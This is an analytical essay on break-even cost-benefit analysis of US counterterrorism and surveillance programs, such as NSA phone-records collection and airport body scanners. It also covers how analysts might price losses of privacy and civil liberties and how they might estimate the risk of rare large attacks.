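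Counts of foiled plots also omit a benefit described in an article on the legal website Just Security. During an emergency, the records might show that foreign plotters have no contacts in the United States, which would let investigators concentrate on the real threat. Ruling out such contacts quickly could save some of the money that agencies spend on false leads, and it gives officials peace of mind. The article treated this benefit as theoretical and suggested that it might justify using the program only in emergencies.

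The Heritage Foundation's *Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act and Metadata Collection* made a broader claim in support of the program, crediting intelligence capabilities, including bulk phone collection, with much of the improvement in the country's ability to foil attacks. That may be true of the capabilities as a group, but it doesn't provide a value of r for the phone program. The FBI's director called the database only "a contributing factor," according to The Washington Times (2013).

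The review group that recommended ending bulk collection still wanted the NSA to have access to phone records. Peter Swire, one of its members, told Marshall-Genzer that knowing who has contacted whom was useful, but the phone companies should hold the records and the NSA should get them with a court order. If a court order can provide most of the useful records, only the extra speed or coverage of a government database can justify its extra cost.

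### What the successor program cost and found

Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015 and created a narrower program close to the one Swire described. Phone companies kept the records, and *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) explains that the NSA could collect them only under court orders. An order for one number could bring in records of the numbers in contact with it (the first hop) and the numbers in contact with those (the second hop).

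The successor's cost became public in 2020, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, reported that the program had cost over $100 million in the three years it operated. That is at least $33 million a year, almost exactly Mueller and Stewart's ceiling. Spreading the $100 million minimum over the four years from 2015 to 2019 gives about $25 million a year, which is below the ceiling. Neither figure includes a price for lost privacy.

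For that money, the program gave the FBI two leads it didn't already have. The FBI looked into one person and took no further action, and it opened an investigation based on the other lead. To cover the $100 million, the second lead alone would have needed a 20% chance of preventing a $500 million attack that would otherwise have succeeded. For an attack on the scale of September 11, a one-in-2,000 chance would have been enough.

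The two programs were different, so the successor's results can't prove that the ceiling for bulk collection was right. They do suggest that the successor's main problem was how little it found. It spent about as much as Mueller and Stewart would have allowed for a program that prevented one Boston-type attack every fifteen years, and it produced one lead worth investigating. For the program to break even, that lead needed a 20% chance of preventing such an attack. Halving the program's cost would have lowered the required chance only to 10%.

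The NSA also kept finding errors and compliance problems in the program's records, despite its efforts to fix them. The program was dormant by the time of the board's report. *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* concluded that "the game is not worth the candle," even though both members considered the program lawful. Bamzai and Nitze also warned against assuming that the country is safe regardless of its security programs. They thought a well-designed program without some of the USA Freedom Act's limits could succeed. Removing those limits might raise r, but it could also give the government access to many more people's records.

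## How are losses of privacy and liberty priced, or left out?

Wider access to phone records would intrude on more people, but the calculations so far leave that intrusion out. It is part of a program's civil-liberties cost, which is the loss of privacy, free expression or freedom from official power that the program causes. An analyst can omit this cost, describe it in words, ask people to value it, look for signs of it in markets and behavior, or calculate its break-even value, which is how large it must be to change the result. The last approach is the most useful for phone records because the break-even value is very low.

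### Leaving the cost out

Mueller and Stewart usually leave the civil-liberties cost out and say so. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* lists privacy among the items missing from their $75 billion cost estimate. Omitting a cost understates C and therefore the break-even threshold. A measure that fails this lenient test would fail by more if the analyst counted privacy.

A pass is harder to interpret than a fail when the test leaves out privacy and liberty. Hardened cockpit doors pass easily and hardly affect anyone's privacy, so that result stands. The FBI's counterterrorism work breaks even if it removes 90% of the risk and there would otherwise be one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. But its agents follow up thousands of leads a day, most of them about people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the resulting loss of privacy and liberty were valued at $3 billion a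 year, an invented figure equal to the budget. The threshold would then double to one such attack every 30 years, and some people who accepted the first threshold would reject the second.

Mueller also focused on benefits because he thought privacy objections alone don't persuade people who fear an attack. In the 2016 interview with the Brennan Center, Stewart added that people who believe they are at war will accept the loss of many civil liberties. A calculation that leaves out privacy may still persuade them, because they don't first have to agree on what privacy is worth.

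In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Metadata*, the president's review group on surveillance asked the broader question of whether any additional safety was worth the sacrifice of privacy, personal liberty and public trust. Analysts who leave out losses of civil liberties can answer that question only when the program's monetary costs alone exceed its benefits.

### Describing it in words

US officials have long known about this gap. Agencies issued 58 significant regulations in response to September 11, and OMB expected many more. OMB's *Draft 2003 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* (2003) gave the public 60 days to suggest how agencies might "identify, quantify and weigh" the costs of such rules, including lost time, convenience, privacy and productivity.

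In *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, Belcore and Ellig (2008) examined the analyses behind the 13 most costly rules that the Department of Homeland Security had issued by the end of 2007. Together the rules cost at least $4 billion a year. Belcore and Ellig found most of the analyses "seriously incomplete" by OMB's standards. Under those standards, an agency that can't express a cost in dollars should try to measure it in physical units, and should describe it in words only if it can't do that either.

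The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, began installing body scanners in 2008. In 2011 a federal appeals court ordered it to ask for public comment. The TSA's 2013 proposed rule included no break-even analysis, and the agency kept its estimates of risk reduction secret. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, asked for at least a break-even analysis. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a formal comment on the proposal, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) argued that the agency could weigh costs and benefits without revealing technical details or threat information.

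The agency added the analysis to the final rule, TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). It put the cost of the scanners at about $205 million a year. To cover that, they must prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. (Stewart and Mueller's threshold of one every 20 months counts all attempts, including those that other layers of security would stop, so the two can't be compared directly.)

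The agency priced one burden on passengers, the delay for those who refuse the scanner and choose a pat-down. It estimated that they wait 70 seconds for an officer of the same gender and that the search takes another 80 seconds. The 2013 proposal valued passengers' time at $43.44 an hour, so each 150-second delay was worth $1.81. In the final rule, these delays add up to $2.6 million a year, just over 1% of the total cost.

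The agency put no price on being touched by a stranger or being scanned. It wrote that it couldn't produce a figure for "perceived privacy issues" and had discussed them in words instead. It also noted that no member of the public had proposed a method for valuing them, though OMB had asked for one thirteen years earlier. In its defense, the agency cited its privacy safeguards and court rulings that the scanners were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. By then the scanners also used software that marks suspicious objects on a generic outline instead of showing the passenger's body.

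A cost described only in words adds nothing to C, so it doesn't affect the threshold. But even a small dollar value could change the threshold. Suppose passengers went through the scanners 500 million times a year (an invented figure) and each scan cost the passenger ten cents' worth of privacy. To break even, the scanners would then have to prevent one attack every 4 to 19 years. At $1 a scan, they would have to prevent one every 18 months to 7 years.

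Critics can't treat the TSA's published threshold as a minimum, the way they can treat Mueller and Stewart's, because the TSA also left out the indirect losses from an attack, such as damage to the wider economy. Counting those losses would make the scanners easier to justify, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the loss of privacy.

Scoring privacy losses is a middle option between describing them in words and pricing them in dollars. Morgan (2014), in *Security vs. Liberty*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, complained that nobody measured the effect of surveillance on privacy in any useful way. Morgan designed a form that sets a program's privacy concerns against its safeguards. The concerns include collecting personal information, using it for another purpose and touching on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech. The safeguards include court oversight,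 restricted access and audits. An analyst could use a form like this to show that one surveillance program is more intrusive than another, but not whether either is worth its cost, because a score can't be added to a sum of money.

### Asking people what they would pay or accept

Economists often value things that nobody sells by asking people to make hypothetical choices. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003) knew of no market data on how people trade liberty against safety, so for *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* they surveyed about 95 Harvard Law School students in spring 2002. The students chose between two ways of screening airline passengers. Airlines could search everyone, delaying all passengers, or single out people who fitted a terrorist profile based partly on race and national origin, each of whom would face ten extra minutes of searches.

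Half of the students read that they would not be singled out, and the other half read that they would. The table shows the share of each group that favored profiling.

| Delay for everyone without profiling | Only others singled out | Respondent singled out (all) | Respondent singled out (white) | Respondent singled out (nonwhite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 44.7% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 25.0% |
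| 30 minutes | 55.3% | 52.1% | 62.5% | 31.3% |
| 60 minutes | 73.9% | 56.3% | 65.6% | 37.5% |

In the group that would not be singled out, support for profiling passed 50% when it would avoid a delay of somewhere between 10 and 30 minutes. At the TSA's value of time, those delays are worth about $7 and $22 a flight. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concluded that the students didn't treat this liberty as absolute, since 29% would accept profiling to save an hour but not to save ten minutes. *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2005) reports later surveys that again found support for profiling when the alternatives were slow.

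It would be a mistake to use $7 to $22 as the price of being profiled, because the students who produced that range were trading other people's liberty for their own time. Among students who would be searched themselves, the length of the delay made little difference to whether they accepted profiling, but nonwhite students were about half as likely as white students to accept it. Only 16 nonwhite students answered that version, so the percentages are rough, but an average across all passengers would still hide who bears the loss.

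In September 2008, Potoglou, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 2,058 people in the United Kingdom online for *Quantifying individuals' trade-offs between privacy, liberty and security* (2010). Each respondent saw eight sets of three imaginary rail journeys and, for each set, chose one journey or chose not to travel. The journeys differed in their cameras, searches, security staff and waiting times, in how many terrorist plots the authorities disrupted, and in how much security added to the fare, from 75 pence to £3.

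The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a journey's appeal. For people earning less than £20,000 a year, ordinary security cameras raised it by 0.55 points and each extra pound on the fare lowered it by 0.33. Dividing the first number by the second gives the value of the cameras to these passengers, £1.66 a journey. Averaged over all income groups, the main results were:

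- £2.03 for ordinary cameras, compared with none
- £3.10 for cameras that also recognize faces
- £2.41 for metal detectors and X-rays for everyone, compared with no checks
- £0.28 for adding police, armed police and soldiers to the rail staff
- £4.44 for disrupting 20 plots a decade instead of one

On average, people would pay extra for the more intrusive cameras, even though 96% said protecting their personal information was important. Views on other measures differed between groups. White-collar workers whom the researchers classed as non-conservative, based on the newspapers they read, disliked the presence of soldiers. By the same arithmetic, those of them earning £20,000 or more would need a fare about 89 pence lower to accept the soldiers.

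A passenger who wants face-recognition cameras may dislike the intrusion but value feeling safer more. The £3.10 combines the two, so these figures don't show that privacy is worthless. Break-even analysis already counts safety as a benefit, through p × L × r, so subtracting £3.10 from the cost of the cameras would count some of that safety twice. To price the loss of civil liberties alone, a survey would have to compare two systems that are equally safe but not equally intrusive.

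Respondents in the experiment never learned the basic fare, although real tickets ranged from £14.90 for a day's travel in London to £179 for an intercity return. Nobody saw a surcharge above £3, so the two highest values exceed any surcharge on offer. Robinson, Potoglou and colleagues (2010), in *Security at what cost?*, applied the same method to passport applications and a major public event, where people face different intrusions, so a price from one setting may not apply in another.

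### Why paying and accepting give different answers

The rail passengers chose how much to pay, but asking people how much money they would accept to give something up can produce a much higher figure. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested this with real money in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). They gave shoppers at a mall either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would link purchases to the shopper's name, then offered to exchange it for the other card. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

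Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found a wider gap in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), a survey of about 2,400 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to give up that privacy.

Income limits what people can pay to keep their privacy but not what they can demand for giving it up, which is one reason for the gap between the two amounts. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so privacy seems more valuable to someone who already has it. The gap is wider for things that money can't easily replace. Some people also refuse on principle to pay for something they regard as already theirs, so in a survey they may offer nothing to keep their records private but demand a very large sum to hand them over.

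How an analyst should price a loss of privacy depends on who starts with the right. If people are entitled to keep their phone records from the government, collecting the records takes something from them, and the analyst should ask how much money they would accept in exchange. If the government is entitled to the records, the analyst should ask how much people would pay to keep them private. A survey can't establish who has the right, but the choice between these two starting points could multiply the civil-liberties cost by sixteen.

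If privacy losses are measured by the compensation people would accept, one person who refuses any sum makes the total infinite, and no program could pass. Measuring them by willingness to pay gives more weight to the rich. Potoglou and colleagues found that people earning over £20,000 would pay £2.46 for ordinary cameras, compared with £1.66 for those earning less, largely because an extra pound mattered less to them. Regulators could correct for this by using one average value for everybody, as the Department of Transportation does for the value of a statistical life.

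### Traces in markets and behavior

Researchers can look at what people did after learning about surveillance instead of asking them hypothetical questions. The New America Foundation (2015) argued that the NSA debate had focused too narrowly on national security versus individual privacy and should consider a broader range of costs. One such cost is lost sales. In August 2013, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that US cloud-computing companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years because foreign customers no longer trusted them with their data.

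Even the low end of Castro's forecast, about $7 billion a year, is more than 200 times the $33.3 million ceiling for the phone-records program. But it would be wrong to charge it all to that program, because Castro was forecasting the effect of PRISM, which was aimed at foreigners. The forecast also assumed that US companies would lose 10% to 20% of the foreign market, and part of that loss would be a gain for their foreign competitors. An analyst who counts only costs to Americans can include all of the lost profit, but that is much smaller than the lost sales.

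People may also change what they read. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after Snowden's disclosures of June 2013, and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Jonathon Penney found a sudden drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects in the same month. These studies are better evidence of a chilling effect than surveys in which people say they would be more careful, but they still don't yield a price, because Wikipedia is free to read.

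Sales and searches also change only when people know about a program, so the phone-records program had no effect on them while it was secret. An analyst who relied on such evidence would have to conclude that the program did no harm until June 2013, and that Snowden caused the harm by revealing it. People who think the government wrongs someone by secretly collecting their records need a different measure of harm.

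### Harms to political life

The costs discussed so far fall mostly on identifiable people, such as a passenger who is patted down or an innocent person whom the FBI investigates. An analyst can in principle add up these costs person by person. Surveillance can also damage political life in ways that this method misses. An official who has discovered wrongdoing may decide not to phone a reporter because the government keeps a record of the call. Readers then miss the story, and a survey asking how much they value the privacy of their own phone records would not include that loss.

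The same problem would arise with votes. Suppose many people would sell their vote in a national election for $50, since one vote almost never changes the outcome. Multiplying $50 by the number of voters would not give the value of free elections, because each seller assumes that everyone else will still vote freely. Likewise, someone who would sell a year of phone records for $50 is probably imagining a country in which reporters, opposition politicians and their sources still have their privacy.

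A better survey would ask people what they would pay in taxes for the government to stop collecting everyone's records, and would ask them to consider the effects on society as well as on their own privacy. Most respondents would still have little idea how often surveillance stops a source from speaking or discourages a protest. The analysis also needs a separate estimate of the expected cost of officials using the records against political opponents.

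Until someone can measure political harms, an analyst should list them separately from harms to individuals. Otherwise, readers may mistake a low price from a survey of individuals for the full civil-liberties cost.

### Solving for the value of privacy

Break-even analysis can avoid choosing a price by treating privacy as the unknown. Let M be the yearly cost in money and N the number of people whom the program affects. The program breaks even when the average civil-liberties cost per person is:

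v* = (p × L × r − M) / N

For the phone-records program, p × L × r is the $33.3 million ceiling that Threatpost reported, and N is the 2013 US population of about 316 million. If the program had cost nothing to run, v* would be about 10.5 cents a year. Anyone who accepts the ceiling and values the harm of the intrusion to the average American at more than v* must reject the program.

Running the program used up some of that allowance. If it cost $25 million a year, the lower estimate for its successor, only $8.3 million would remain to cover the loss of privacy, or less than three cents per person. At the $100 million that Mueller estimated, the program would fail the break-even test even if nobody minded the loss of privacy.

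The ten cents is an average, so the program could fail the cost-benefit test even if most people didn't object. If 99 out of every 100 Americans didn't care whether the NSA had their phone records, but the other one put the harm from the intrusion at more than $10.54 a year, the program would fail even with no running costs.

The $5 a month in Winegar and Sunstein's survey comes to $60 a year, about 570 times the break-even value. Their question covered much more than phone records and wasn't about counterterrorism, but the program would fail the break-even test even if phone records accounted for only about 1/570 of the $60. It doesn't matter much here whether the analyst uses the $5 or the $80, because both are far above the break-even value.

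A defender of the program can raise the threshold by disputing the benefits. If the program would prevent one attack like September 11 every thousand years, its benefit is $200 million a year. Subtracting Mueller's $100 million leaves a threshold of 32 cents per person. Econlib's *NSA Surveillance*, an article on an economics website, assumes that a successful attack costs $1 billion, that half of all attempts succeed, and that finding a terrorist in advance gives the government a 20% chance of preventing an attack. On those assumptions, finding one terrorist is worth $100 million. If a program cost nothing to run and each year found one terrorist who would otherwise have gone unnoticed, it would also break even at 32 cents per person.

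These values remain small because the program affected almost everyone. The same benefit could justify a much deeper intrusion on each person if the NSA targeted only a few. If it obtained records on 10,000 people under court orders (an invented figure) and produced $33.3 million in benefits, the break-even value would be $3,330 per person. This is one way to express the usual preference for targeted surveillance over bulk collection.

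### Rights as limits

All of these methods depend on the assumption that enough safety could justify any loss of liberty, which many people reject. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are "side constraints" on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, a government can't justify an unlawful search by showing that it saves more than it costs, any more than a hospital can justify killing one patient to save five others with the organs. The government would have to rule out the options that violate rights before using cost-benefit analysis to choose among the rest.

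Morgan's thesis summarizes both sides of this argument in debates over surveillance. Defenders of liberty hold that civil liberties are inalienable and that eroding them threatens the country more than terrorism does. They also doubt that governments will restore liberties once a threat has passed. Those who put security first reply that nobody can enjoy liberty without it. Morgan cites the judge Richard Posner, who argued that the government has a moral duty to violate even constitutional rights when necessary to avoid catastrophic harm to the nation.

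Viscusi and Zeckhauser argued that neither people who reject any risk of terrorism nor people who reject any loss of liberty can hold their position consistently. They plotted expected losses from terrorism against the level of civil liberties. Near the top of the liberty scale, each further gain in liberty adds more to expected losses than the one before. Letting passengers board without passing a metal detector, for instance, would protect their privacy a little more but make hijacking much easier. Eliminating the risk would mean abandoning most liberties, and keeping every liberty at its maximum would mean accepting an enormous risk, so people have to choose a point in between.

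September 11 raised the perceived curve and made it steeper. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the best response was to give up some liberty and also accept more risk than people had previously thought they faced. They observed that police don't normally stop and inspect cars along the roadside but would if a serial killer were on the loose.

This reply works well against the claim that a liberty must never give way, whatever the danger, but it is weaker against the view that rights give way only when the danger is grave. Someone can accept roadblocks during a hunt for a killer and still deny that the government may search cars whenever the benefit exceeds the cost by a dollar. The survey doesn't settle the matter either. Some students changed their minds to save an hour, but 26% of those who would not be singled out still opposed profiling. Also, one purpose of a right is to protect a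 minority when most people would find it convenient to search its members.

The curve also assumes that giving up liberty increases safety. Some of the defenders of liberty Morgan describes deny this, and the phone-records program supports them, since it collected records on nearly everyone without clearly preventing a single attack. People who see rights as limits and people who see them as costs would both reject a power that has no benefit, so their disagreement matters only for powers that work.

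## How can anyone judge whether a break-even threshold is met?

Break-even analysis produces a threshold, and someone must judge whether the real figure lies above or below it. This is easy when the threshold is 300 attacks a year like the Boston Marathon bombing, because few people believe the United States would suffer that many without the security measures being assessed. A threshold of one attack like September 11 every 60 years is much harder to judge. The record of past attacks helps, but security measures may have kept the number down, the worst kind of attack may not have happened yet, and terrorists can change their plans.

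### Does a low death toll mean that the threat is small?

Supporters of security spending can argue that attacks are rare because the spending works. Mueller and Stewart accepted this possibility and asked how many deaths the measures would have to be preventing. As their benchmark, they used a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, which risk regulators commonly treat as bordering on unacceptable. From data for 1970 to 2007, they estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at one in 3.5 million, so terrorism deaths would have to rise thirty-five-fold to reach the benchmark.

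In a population of about 310 million, that means a rise from about 90 deaths a year to 3,100. Anyone defending the measures on this ground must believe they prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year. That would take one attack like September 11, or eighteen like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, every year. Mueller and Stewart thought the death toll would have been much lower even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded.

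The benchmark leaves out cost, so it is not a break-even threshold. Cockpit doors reduce a risk far below one in 100,000 and are still worth buying because they are cheap. The two tests can also give different results for the same spending. At $6.5 million a life, saving 3,000 lives a year would be worth about $20 billion, well short of the $75 billion cost. But preventing an attack like September 11 every year would be worth $200 billion, because most of the loss from that attack was economic.

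The timing of plots is more direct evidence. In their 2014 paper, Mueller and Stewart pointed out that few plots appeared in the months and years after September 11, before most of the government's new defenses were working, although officials had expected many. Intelligence agencies thought as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives might be in the country, but in 2005 the FBI and other agencies reported that they hadn't found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell. If the new defenses were preventing many attacks, there should have been some attacks before those defenses were working.

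The lack of early plots is evidence only against the claim that the extra $75 billion a year explains the low death toll. It doesn't show that all counterterrorism is useless, since the older defenses were already working, the public had become more watchful, and the United States and its allies had driven al-Qaeda out of its base in Afghanistan.

Insurance premiums give another estimate of the chance of an attack, and insurers lose money if they set them too low. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. Dividing the premium by the property's value gives an annual chance of attack below one in 30,000. This could be too low because the federal government had agreed to bear part of any large loss, and because an attack that destroyed only a tenth of the property could be ten times as likely at the same premium.

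### Rare attacks that could outweigh all the others

An average of past deaths is a poor guide if one future attack could kill more people than all the earlier ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, and fitted curves to the remaining attacks that killed at least ten. They used the curves to calculate the chance that that many attacks would include at least one as deadly as New York's. To see how much the answer depended on a few large attacks, they repeated the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data.

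One of their curves was a power law, in which the probability of an attack that kills x people is proportional to x^−2.4. The probability of an attack that kills x people or more then falls as x^−1.4, so multiplying x by ten makes such attacks about 25 times as rare. Two other curves, on which huge attacks are rarer still, fitted the data about equally well. The table shows the chance of at least one attack somewhere in the world as deadly as the one on New York. The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depend on how many deadly attacks of any size happen each year.

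| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, with 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, with 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, with 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

A version of the power law that didn't fix the cutoff at ten deaths gave 35% for the historical period. Clauset and Woodard therefore put the historical chance of an attack as large as September 11 at 11% to 35%, and concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

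A chance of 11% to 35% over 40 years means about one such attack every 90 to 340 years. To pay for itself by preventing attacks on this scale, the increase in US spending would have to stop one every 32 months. Even the 94% forecast, the highest in the table, implies only one attack every three and a half years worldwide.

The estimates are less decisive for the FBI's threshold of one September 11 every 60 years. Clauset and Woodard noted that their data include only attacks that happened, so the estimates already reflect past prevention. If prevention stopped half of the largest attacks, there would otherwise have been one every 45 to 170 years. The FBI's threshold falls inside that range, but only some of those attacks would have been in the United States.

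Other statisticians doubted that the past could support such estimates. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, observed that a risk of 11% to 35% sounds ominous but seems negligible when expressed as a daily chance of about one in 100,000. White also used the assassinations of US presidents to show that history can be a poor guide to rare human acts. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast based on the record would have been zero for the next 40 years, but three were killed by 1901. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have been five for the twentieth century, and there was one.

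Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in another discussion with the same title, tested the method on simulated data with a known answer. In two of their six tests, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time, instead of 90%. They were also wary of the assumption that the death toll of each attack is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes.

The shape of the curve matters because L in the benefit formula has to be an average loss. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks as deadly as September 11 or worse account for only about a tenth of expected deaths from attacks that kill ten or more. But for international attacks, Clauset and Woodard estimated an exponent of 1.93. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average, because the rare giant attacks outweigh all the others. An analyst therefore has to assume a maximum attack size, and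 that assumption can determine the result.

Mueller and Stewart wanted people who fear nuclear terrorism to pay for nuclear security instead of general protection, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that without such spending, terrorists would explode a nuclear weapon in Manhattan once every 200 years, at a cost of $5 trillion. The expected loss is $25 billion a year, so general spending of $75 billion a year couldn't break even against this risk even by eliminating it. A program to lock up uranium and plutonium for $2 billion a year would break even by removing 8% of the risk.

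Their argument is persuasive for bag searches and guards at public buildings, which would do almost nothing to stop a nuclear attack. It is weaker for intelligence work, since an agent who investigates ordinary plots might also discover a nuclear one. An analyst should count each measure's effect on every kind of attack, but a catastrophic loss can't justify a measure that doesn't make the catastrophe less likely or less harmful.

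### Attackers who change their plans

Terrorists, unlike storms, may look for the weakest building. The Department of Homeland Security has often defined risk as the probability of an attack (threat) times the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) times the harm if it does (consequence). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this formula can misdirect money. It ignores correlations between the three numbers, and the risks it gives for separate targets can't simply be added up.

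Suppose, as an invented example, that terrorists are equally likely to be capable or inept. Capable terrorists carry out one attack a year and cause $1 billion in damage each time, while inept ones carry out one attack a decade and cause $10 million. Multiplying the average frequency by the average loss per attack gives $278 million a year. The true expected loss is about $500 million a year, because the terrorists who attack more often also do more damage per attack.

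Adding up targets gives the wrong answer when attackers can switch between them. If guards stop 90% of the attacks on one railway station, but two-thirds of the thwarted attackers succeed at another station instead, the guards have removed only 30% of the risk. The attack frequency at which the guards break even is then three times as high as it would be if the thwarted attackers gave up.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) showed that an attacker's knowledge can also undermine the analysis. In one of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Under a standard analysis, the attacker will choose B because it has the better odds, so the defender should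 concentrate on B, which saves an expected 540,000 lives.

But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker would then try A. In this case, splitting the defenses saves 576,000 lives, so it is the better choice. Brown and Cox recommended choosing the defense that does best in the worst case across all the probabilities that fit what the defender knows. Cox similarly proposed working out the attacker's best response to each possible defense before choosing one.

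Break-even analysis needs less information than these models because it doesn't require settling on one value of p. If a measure fails to break even at every plausible attack frequency, it fails whatever the attackers decide. But the estimate of r must account for how attackers respond, and so must any plan to cut defenses that now seem unnecessary, since attackers may notice the cut.

Mueller and Stewart thought that terrorists' adaptation mostly strengthened their case, because it means that guarding particular places achieves less than it seems to. Terrorists who want to attack the US military have usually chosen recruiting offices in cities over well-guarded bases, and anyone determined to kill people can find an unprotected target.

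Mueller and Stewart also warned against assuming that every change in terrorists' tactics is a response to security measures. James Loy, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, argued that terrorists turned to shoe bombs after airlines hardened their cockpit doors. Mueller and Stewart replied that few of the new doors were in place when the shoe bomber acted in late 2001, and that cockpit doors had never been a defense against bombs.

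### Should deaths from terrorism count for more?

People dread terrorism more than most other causes of death, which is why Robinson and colleagues suggested doubling the value of a statistical life for terrorism deaths. One argument for doing so is that public spending should follow what the public wants. Fear also causes harm, for example when people stop flying or avoid city centers.

Mueller and Stewart preferred to use the ordinary value of a life and add the economic and psychological damage of each kind of attack separately. Doubling the value of a life as well could count some of that damage twice. They also observed that dread varies between attacks. The Fort Hood shooting killed 13 people but doesn't seem to have caused widespread fear.

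They mainly argued that a government responsible for public safety should be roughly risk neutral. If it pays more to prevent a death from terrorism than a death on the road, it will save fewer people with the same money. They noted that even agencies that regulate nuclear power and pollution are rarely as risk averse as those in charge of homeland security.

Neither side's position changes the result for the $75 billion. If the spending saved 300 lives a year (an invented figure) and had no other benefits, each life would have to be worth $250 million for it to break even, nearly forty times the usual $6.5 million. Doubling the value of a life can change the result only in closer cases, such as the FBI's budget.

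### Packages and their parts

A package can fail while one of its parts passes, as with the cockpit doors. Suppose, using invented figures, that $10 billion of the $75 billion produces $30 billion in benefits and the other $65 billion produces $5 billion. The package fails, but abolishing all of it would leave the country $20 billion a year worse off than keeping the good part.

A package of measures that passes a break-even test can also contain parts that fail it. In *The Limits of Quantification*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) described a Department of Justice rule that made public toilets easier to use for people in wheelchairs. For rooms with doors that open outward, the yearly cost exceeded the measurable benefits by $32.6 million, or just under 5 cents for each of 677 million uses. The rule would break even if users valued their safety, independence and freedom from humiliation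 at that amount per use.

For rooms with doors that open inward, the figure was about $2.20 a use, because the alterations cost more and helped fewer people. Combining the two gives less than 8 cents, which would hide the more doubtful part of the rule. Legislators considering a bundle of security powers should likewise ask for a separate threshold for each power they could adopt or reject on its own.

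### Evidence that the public can't see

Officials often say they have stopped plots they can't discuss. Washington Post reporter Dana Priest, who often heard this, asked for examples the newspaper could print, even in general terms, and received none. Mueller and Stewart added that police forces usually publicize the plots they stop, so it would be odd if only the biggest ones stayed secret.

Some cases may also be missing from the public record because prosecutors often find it easier to prove a lesser crime. By one FBI estimate, only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges. Mueller and Stewart looked for suspects who had been released after short sentences and found none of them in later terrorism cases. Either these people were never serious terrorists, or a minor conviction was enough to stop them.

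Some terrorists may also be clever enough never to get caught, but Mueller and Stewart asked why, more than a decade after September 11, any such terrorists had still not attacked. Officials may still have secret successes, because publishing a case can expose an informant. But people with security clearances can examine secret cases, as Obama's review group did for the phone-records program, so secrecy is a reason to have independent reviewers rather than to assume that the threshold is met.

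### Sunstein's defense of the method

Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, conceded that break-even analysis can be little more than a hunch if the analyst knows nothing about the missing number. He suggested three ways to make it more disciplined.

The most useful way to judge this is to find a lower or upper bound on the benefits. Sunstein's example is a rule to reduce rape in prisons, which would cost $470 million a year. The agency couldn't say how many rapes the rule would prevent, but it knew that at least 160,000 happened each year and thought that preventing one was worth about $500,000. The rule would break even by preventing 940, or 0.6% of the total. The agency was confident that the rule would prevent at least 1%.

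An analyst who can't find a bound may be able to compare the unknown value with one that regulators already use. For example, the value of a statistical life can serve as a ceiling for the value of preventing a nonfatal injury. If no comparison is available, the agency can at least state the conditions under which the measure would be worthwhile, which Sunstein called conditional justification. Stating them shows what information is missing.

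A conditional justification is easily mistaken for a full one. In another of Sunstein's examples, airport scanners cost $900 million a year, and the agency approves them because a single attack could cost far more. If an attack would cost $26 billion, the average that Stewart and Mueller used for body scanners, the scanners must prevent one every 29 years to break even, and the size of the loss doesn't show that they would.

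In *Breaking Bad*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubted that officials who can't estimate a number can reliably say how high or low it might be. People in the same agency tend to reinforce one another's views and dismiss disasters that haven't happened yet. Before September 11, for example, officials failed to anticipate that terrorists would use airliners as weapons. Mueller and Stewart accuse security officials of the opposite mistake, dwelling on the worst case and ignoring how unlikely it is. An analyst therefore can't correct for bias by always adjusting in the same direction.

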